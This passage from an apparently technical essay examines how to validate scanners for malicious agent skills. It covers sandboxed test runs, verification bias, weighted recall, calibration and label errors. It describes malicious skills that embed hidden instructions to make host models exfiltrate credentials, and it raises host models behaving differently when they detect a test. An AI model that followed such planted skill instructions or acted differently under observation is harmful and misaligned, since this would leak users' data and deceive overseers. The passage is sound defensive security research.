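SkillSentry's main advantage on the two mixed benchmarks is its low false positive rate. On MalSkillBench, skill-vetter had a slightly higher F1 (97.4% against SkillSentry's 96.4%). Like the scanners' earlier scores, these figures measure how well the results match labels for harmful skills, not how well they predict behaviour. Li and colleagues don't name the host model that ran the skills, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the tests and judged the evidence.

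They also switched off parts of the tool to see what each contributed. Without findings from the text to guide the runs, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because general tasks rarely met the conditions that trigger the harmful behaviour. This is a good argument for scanners, since a finding may predict an agent's behaviour poorly and still be the best available hint about what to test.

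Removing the runs without the skill raised the average false positive rate from 3.2% to 10%, and no longer requiring a completed effect raised it to 34%. Many of the rates in this part of the study are multiples of 4%, which suggests samples of about 25 skills, so small differences between the rates could be due to chance.

The runs are slow and use many input tokens. On 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill, compared with 51 seconds for skill-scanner with model review, and used about 20 times as many input tokens. At that speed, checking the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot one at a time would take about three months. That estimate doesn't include the hundreds of repetitions needed to rule out a rare event.

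### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

*Do Not Mention This to the User*, the source of the 0.16% base rate, ran tests on a larger scale. Of its 98,380 skills, 4,287 had matched a suspicious pattern. The researchers ran each of these in a container with fake access keys and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. They started each skill three to five times through its documented entry points, with varied inputs written by GPT-5.2, and stopped execution after 60 seconds.

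In 762 cases, the skill did something that warranted review, such as sending out a fake key, contacting an undocumented address, decoding hidden code or trying to gain administrator rights. Two researchers independently compared the logs and code with what each skill claimed to do. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious, counting a skill only if both judged it at least probably malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers.

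The registries later removed all 157 skills, which gives the labels some outside support, although the maintainers had received the researchers' evidence. The study also reports 99.6% precision for the whole procedure, but the test was easy. Its malicious skills came from the 157 already confirmed, and its harmless ones had matched no suspicious pattern, so the test left out the hardest cases, harmless skills that look suspicious.

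The larger problem for predicting an agent's behaviour is that the study doesn't describe a host model reading SKILL.md in the containers and deciding what to do. Its runs are good evidence about scripts, but 84% of the 632 vulnerabilities the researchers listed in the 157 skills were in SKILL.md.

The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills they had run but not confirmed. They judged that 93.2% contained malicious behaviour that the runs hadn't triggered, for instance because it depended on a date or a particular kind of computer. If that share holds for all 4,130, the registries contained about 4,000 malicious skills, or 4% of the total instead of 0.16%. But nobody had seen these skills do anything harmful, and the 60-second runs can't show whether the reviewers found missed attacks or read too much into suspicious code.

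### Limits of test runs, and what can be done about them

The most obvious reason a test misses a behaviour is that the condition that triggers it is never met. SkillSentry reads the condition from the skill's text and creates it using decoys. Without the decoys, its average F1 on the two mixed benchmarks fell from 96% to 85%. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) similarly prepares files, mock credentials and saved data to suit each test, and supplies stand-ins for missing programs such as a Gmail client. Longer runs and several sessions in a row can reveal delayed behaviour. These methods don't help if the skill's files contain no trace of the condition, which is another reason to report an untriggered finding as unresolved, not safe.

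An artificial environment can also change what the agent does. *AgentTrap* (2026) loads skills in a realistic agent framework but replaces its tools with restricted ones that log every effect. This is safer than using the real tools, though an agent may respond differently when a restricted tool fails. *RuntimeTickets* avoids some of that difference by leaving the framework intact and redirecting only the outgoing connections.

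The test environment also includes the host model. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) ran flagged skills with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The logs record what that model did, but they are weak evidence of how the agents people use now would behave. A better test would run the skill in the agent people will use, with the same host model and approval settings.

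A host model may also detect that it is in a test, perhaps from a staged-looking password file or a suspiciously empty home directory. It might then behave more cautiously than usual, or more freely if it treats its actions as having no consequences. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens. Investigators can make decoys more realistic, vary how artificial the environment looks to see whether the event rate changes, and compare the results with logs from real sessions. A paired test offers some protection because both versions contain the same clues, unless the flagged passage is itself a clue.

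Judges also make mistakes. Li and colleagues tried different combinations of models for writing SkillSentry's tests and judging the results. Performance averaged 94% when one model did both jobs and 74% when two models split them. So the result depends partly on how the judge interprets the evidence, not only on what the agent did.

Fixed rules avoid this problem when the event is clear, such as a marked string appearing in an upload. They work less well for conversation. If an agent writes "Moving on to phase 3 unless you object" and continues at once, readers may disagree about whether that counts as asking. Investigators can decide how to classify such cases before the runs begin, have two people label a sample of the records without knowing which version of the skill produced them, and report how often the two agree with each other and with the rule.

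## How should a validation study be sampled and scored?

Running a flagged skill can show whether one finding was right. To learn how well a scanner predicts behaviour in general, investigators need to run a sample that includes many skills it didn't flag. They then have to weight the results, because flagged skills usually make up a much larger share of the tests than of the registry.

### Writing down the prediction

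A prediction needs to specify a host model, a harness and a unit of counting, as well as a checkable event. For example, one prediction could be that during one session of an ordinary task, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with default approval settings will send the user's data to an address the user didn't name. The unit here is one session.

The unit affects how investigators should divide their runs among skills. If the prediction concerns an average session, running each of 500 skills once is more informative than running each of ten skills 50 times, because skills usually differ from one another more than repeated runs of the same skill do. Running one skill many times makes sense when the question is about that skill.

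Investigators also need to decide in advance what counts as a flag, such as a SkillSpector score above 50. If they try several thresholds and report the best one, the result will look better than it would on new skills. Other choices made after testing have a similar effect. For example, Sanko and Tian decided to combine two classifiers after seeing how each did on the test set, and they acknowledge that this may slightly overstate the combination's performance.

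The plan should also specify the scanner's version and reviewing model. Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector 2.1.5, while Sanko and Tian tested 2.12.0, so their results describe different software. Investigators should scan each skill once and save the verdict before any host model runs. Yang and colleagues cite Cisco measurements in which skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills across five scans, even with the reviewing model at temperature zero, which is supposed to make its output most repeatable.

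### Why unflagged skills need testing

The easiest study checks only what the scanner flagged, as Gandhi and colleagues did for skills from popular GitHub repositories. Their check gives a good estimate of precision, but it can't measure how many problems the scanner missed, so their recall figures come from labelled benchmarks.

*From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, a tool that has a language model scan a skill and then runs an agent to see whether the agent acts on each finding. The scan found nothing in 128 of 226 popular skills, so SkillAudit never ran a safety test on those. *Do Not Mention This to the User* has the same gap because it ran only the skills that matched a suspicious pattern. If one in 1,000 of the 94,093 skills that didn't match were malicious, the pattern search would have missed about 94 skills. It would then have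 found 157 of 251 malicious skills, a recall of 63%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative. There is often a good reason for the difference. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, for prostate screening, that the definitive examination may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

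Running a harmless skill in a sandbox doesn't hurt anyone, so there is less excuse for leaving the negatives out of a scanner study, but investigators don't have to run all of them. In an invented example, a registry has 10,000 skills and the investigators run 500 of them, once each.

| Group | Skills in registry | Tested | Showed the behaviour | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 400 |
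| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 180 |

The investigators tested one in five of the skills that the scanner flagged and one in 30 of those it didn't. Of the 86 tested skills that showed the behaviour, the scanner had flagged 80 and missed six. Each of the 80 hits represents five skills in the registry and each of the six misses represents 30, so the estimated recall is 400 out of 580, or 69%, compared with 93% without weighting.

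In general, if N₁ skills are flagged and N₀ are not, and the behaviour occurs in shares p₁ and p₀ of the tested skills in each group, then:

recall = (N₁ × p₁) / (N₁ × p₁ + N₀ × p₀)

The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for medical tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, apply it to a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with a normal scan do. The scan's recall is 91% before the correction and 57% after it.

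Verification bias also makes the false positive rate look too high. In the registry example, 29% of the tested skills that didn't show the behaviour had a flag (120 of 414). The corrected rate is 6.4% (600 of 9,420). Precision needs no correction because it depends only on the flagged group.

### How precise is the corrected recall?

The corrected recall in the example depends heavily on the six unflagged skills that showed the behaviour. If four of the 300 unflagged skills had shown it, the estimate would be 77%, and if eight had, it would be 62%. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 83%.

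Cronin and Vickers warn about this situation. In their example, changing the result for one patient out of 500 could raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. If no biopsy had found cancer after a normal scan, the corrected recall would have been 100%. They also simulated large screening studies and found that verifying a larger share of patients overall didn't help if the studies still found few false negatives.

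Testing more unflagged skills would narrow the interval. Testing 1,500 instead of 300 would narrow it to between 60% and 77%, if the rate stayed at 2%. Moving 100 of the original tests from the flagged group to the unflagged group would barely change the original interval.

Investigators can make better use of the extra tests by dividing the unflagged skills into strata. They might test a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold and a smaller share of those with no findings, then weight each stratum by its size. This works badly if a stratum that represents many skills gets few tests. Sanko and Tian estimated from a weighted sample that their phrase list finds 32% of loosening directives. Without one passage that had a weight of 28, the estimate would have been 61%.

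The formula also assumes that the tested skills are a random sample of each group. If investigators pick unflagged skills that look suspicious, they will probably overestimate the number of misses. Missing results can also make the estimate less certain. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists unavailable equipment and patients' refusals among the causes, and a skill may similarly be untestable because it relies on a service that requires a paid account. If 30 of the 300 unflagged skills could not run, the corrected recall could be anywhere from 27% to 69%, depending on how many of those 30 would have shown the behaviour. Replacing them with skills that run more easily would hide this uncertainty.

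Flagged and unflagged skills also need the same kind of test. Investigators can use a finding to choose which decoy to prepare and which task to set, but they have no such guidance for an unflagged skill. If they tailor tests to the flagged skills and use generic ones for the rest, the generic tests will overlook some of the behaviour and the scanner will seem to miss less than it does. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and warns that giving positives a better reference test makes a diagnostic test look better than it is. One solution is to have someone who hasn't seen the scanner's results read every sampled skill and write its test.

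Medical researchers report studies of diagnostic accuracy using STARD, a checklist that includes a flow diagram of the participants. A scanner study could use the same kind of diagram to show how many skills were in the registry, were flagged, and entered the sample, and how many tests failed in each group.

### Are the labels right?

Even a well-drawn sample gives misleading scores if the reference standard is wrong. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills labeled malicious in *Do Not Mention This to the User* and kept 95 as malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and excluded 28 as risky or of unclear intent. In a second collection of skills from public registries, they kept 148 of 193.

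Relabeling 34 skills from malicious to benign raises the recall of AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 from 61% to 73%.

The second team may not have been right about every skill, since the first team had logs from test runs and the two teams defined malice a little differently. Still, the disagreement shows that experts can reach different conclusions about an author's intent even when they have the same files. A study of behaviour can avoid judging intent by scoring an event that appears in a log, such as an upload.

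Constructed datasets contain errors too. Yang and colleagues accepted their labels at first, but later found six skills labelled malicious that contained no identifiable attack. They found them while investigating why scanners had missed certain skills, so they would not have noticed a mislabelled skill that every scanner blocked.

In a behavioural study, mistakes in reading the logs matter most for unflagged skills, because events there are rare and carry a large weight. A judging model that wrongly reports the behaviour in 1% of clean runs would produce about three false events among the 300 unflagged skills in the worked example. If three of the six misses were false, correcting them would raise recall from 69% to 82%. A person should therefore check every reported event in the unflagged group, as well as a random sample of the runs in which the judge reported no event.

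### Planted text and natural cases

The behaviour of interest may be so rare in real skills that a random sample contains very little of it, so researchers often plant examples. SkillAudit tested its scanner on 29 skills into which people had inserted risks from the tool's list of 21 patterns, such as hidden instructions or missing network timeouts. Experts labelled 186 findings. The scanner recovered 169 of them (90.9%) and reported another 50 that the experts hadn't labelled.

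This is reasonable evidence that the scanner can detect the risks it targets. It is weaker evidence about real skills, because the people who planted the risks chose them from the scanner's own categories. The planted skills were also unusually dense, with more than six labelled findings each, whereas the scanner reported about one finding per real skill (241 in 226 skills). At the planted set's rate of false alarms per skill, the real skills would have produced about 390 false alarms, more than the total number of findings reported. We therefore can't assume that the scanner's 77% precision on planted text holds for real skills.

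Yang and colleagues also found that scanners' scores were generally lower and more variable on natural skills than on constructed ones. With GPT-5.4, skill-scanner caught between 81% and 97% of the malicious skills in each of five constructed datasets. It caught 39% and 99% in two natural datasets.

A perfect score on planted text would still not validate a prediction about behaviour. The 90.9% measures whether the scanner found a passage, and no host model had to read the passage for the answer to be correct. When SkillAudit's developers ran agents on the findings from the 226 real skills, the tool confirmed the following shares:

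| Host model and harness | Findings confirmed by running the agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 in Codex | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 53% |

The scanner had produced the same findings for all three. Each test targeted a particular finding, so the rates in ordinary use may well be lower. A language model also judged the logs. SkillAudit still comes closer to a behavioural validation than most scanner tests, because it measures whether a risk exists separately from how an agent responds to it.

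Planted cases can still be useful for checking whether a scanner recognises a dangerous but rare instruction. Investigators should report recall on planted and natural cases separately.

### Copies and publishers

About half of the 3.8 million SKILL.md files in the dataset Sanko and Tian used are exact copies of another file. Malicious skills can be just as repetitive. A single attacker accounted for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*.

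Counting copies as separate evidence makes confidence intervals too narrow. A standard approximation for the loss of information is:

effective sample size = number tested / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of skills tested per publisher, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a publisher, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 200 flagged skills in the worked example came from 40 publishers with five skills each, and ρ was 0.5. The effective sample size would be 200 / 3, or about 67, and the interval around the 40% precision would widen from 33–47% to 28–52%.

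Sanko and Tian offer a good model for this problem. They removed exact duplicates and allowed at most two passages per repository in each stratum. In a separate analysis of how directives spread, they grouped skills with very similar wording into families. A behavioural study could similarly sample publishers or families first and then choose one or two skills from each.

Grouping also matters when investigators tune a threshold on some of the data. If one copy of a skill is in the tuning data and another is in the test data, the scanner may appear to generalise only because its threshold was tuned on the same skill. Investigators should therefore keep every member of a family on the same side of the split.

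Removing copies slightly changes what the study measures. The results estimate how well the scanner does on distinct skills, whereas a user is more likely to encounter a skill that thousands of people have copied or installed. If investigators know how many times each skill has been installed, they can also report results weighted by installations.

### Which scores to report

A study should report recall, the false positive rate and precision, each with an interval. In the worked example, these are 69% (50% to 83%), 6.4% (5.7% to 7.1%) and 40% (33% to 47%), assuming no copies. F1 and overall accuracy are less useful here. Predicting that no skill would show the behaviour would be correct for about 94.2% of the registry, while predicting it for all the flagged skills and no others would be correct for about 92.2%.

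A prediction can be a yes or no, or it can be a probability, such as a 40% chance that the host model will upload the user's data. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed rates, so that the behaviour occurs in about 40% of the cases rated at 40%. Investigators can convert a scanner's scores into probabilities by measuring how often the behaviour occurs at each score level in one sample. They can then check those probabilities on another sample.

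The Brier score measures how far stated risks are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated risk − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The table gives the score for three ways of predicting behaviour in the example registry, where the host model's average rate is 5.8%.

| Prediction | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Brier score |
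|---|---|---|---|
| Host's average rate for every skill | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.055 |
| A flag means it will happen | 100% | 0% | 0.078 |
| Observed rate for each group | 40% | 2% | 0.042 |

Treating a flag as a certainty is worse than ignoring the scanner and giving every skill the average risk. Using the observed rates reduces the error by about 24% compared with the average. The same flags can therefore make predictions worse or better, depending on how much confidence the user places in them. (The last row is slightly flattering because the rates come from the same sample, so the gain needs confirmation on new skills.)

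Existing severity labels would work poorly as stated risks. With GPT-5.4, SkillAudit confirmed 46% of high-severity findings, 57% of medium ones and 62% of low ones. The labels could still be correct, because severity describes how bad an outcome would be, and a missing timeout is easier to trigger than a data theft. SkillAudit's scoring formula multiplies the penalty for an untested finding by a default "exploitability" value of 0.6. Treating that value as the chance of confirmation would overestimate that chance for all three hosts.

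Sanko and Tian ran a simple calibration check for text labels. When their detector was at least 90% confident about a passage, it was right 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues report a "calibrated F1", but this is F1 with the malicious and benign classes weighted equally and is unrelated to stated risks.

A scanner should also do better than a list of keywords, which takes almost no computation. It may not, since Sanko and Tian's phrase list had a higher F1 than the static rules of either scanner they tested. The comparison is fairest if both methods flag the same number of skills. Investigators can make this comparison without new runs by using the weights from the original sample, five for each flagged skill and 30 for each unflagged one.

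For example, suppose the keyword list matches 60 of the 80 skills that the scanner flagged and that showed the behaviour, and three of the six unflagged skills that showed it. These represent 60 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 390 skills in the registry. If the list also matches 50 flagged and 12 unflagged skills that didn't show the behaviour, those represent another 610. The list would then flag 1,000 skills, as the scanner does, with a recall of 67% and a precision of 39%. The scanner's recall of 69% and precision of 40% would be no real improvement on the list.

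### Testing on a new host model

Risk estimates calibrated on one host model may be badly wrong for another. Someone who averaged SkillAudit's results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 might expect an agent to act on 30% of the findings, but with GPT-5.4 the agent acted on 53%.

A validation study should keep at least one host model out of the tuning, preferably from a different developer, and report its results separately. With several hosts, investigators can leave out each one in turn. If the scanner's predictions fail on the new host, investigators should check whether flagged skills still show the behaviour much more often than unflagged ones. If they do, the scanner's ranking still holds, and a small sample of new runs may be enough to correct the stated risks. No correction will help if flagged and unflagged skills now show the behaviour at the same rate.

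The study needs to be repeated for each new version of the host model and after any change to the harness that affects approvals or the loading of skills. If the rate of the behaviour among flagged skills fell from 40% to 25%, a repeat with 200 of them would probably detect the change, but one with 50 usually wouldn't. The unflagged skills need new runs too. If the new model showed the behaviour in 4% of them instead of 2%, and nothing else changed, including the flags, the scanner's recall would fall from 69% to 53%.

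### A checklist

The table shows how fully existing studies meet each requirement for validating predictions about a host model's behaviour. For several requirements, the only good examples come from studies of text or malicious intent.

| Requirement | Status for behaviour | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Event, host, harness and threshold fixed before the runs | Partly met | Zhao and colleagues set rules for interpreting logs in advance |
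| Random samples of flagged and unflagged skills, with weights | None found | Sanko and Tian weighted a stratified sample of text |
| Same tests for both groups, written and judged without seeing the verdict | None found | Ning and colleagues ran attacks whether or not scanners had caught them |
| Second check of events and of a sample of non-events | Partly met | *Do Not Mention This to the User* had two reviewers and a later check of unconfirmed skills |
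| Natural and planted cases reported separately | Partly met | Yang and colleagues did this for malicious intent |
| Copies and publishers grouped | Met | Taneja and Weber ran one skill per publisher |
| Recall, false positive rate and precision, with intervals | Partly met | Taneja and Weber gave an interval for how often an agent attempted a documented action |
| Stated risks checked against observed rates on new skills | None found | Sanko and Tian checked their detector's confidence on text |
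| Gain over a keyword list and the host's average rate | None found | Sanko and Tian compared scanners with a phrase list on text |
| Test on a host model not used in tuning | Partly met | *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* compared three hosts on the same findings, without tuning a prediction |
| Repeat after each model change | Partly met | Schmotz and colleagues compared successive models, without scanners |
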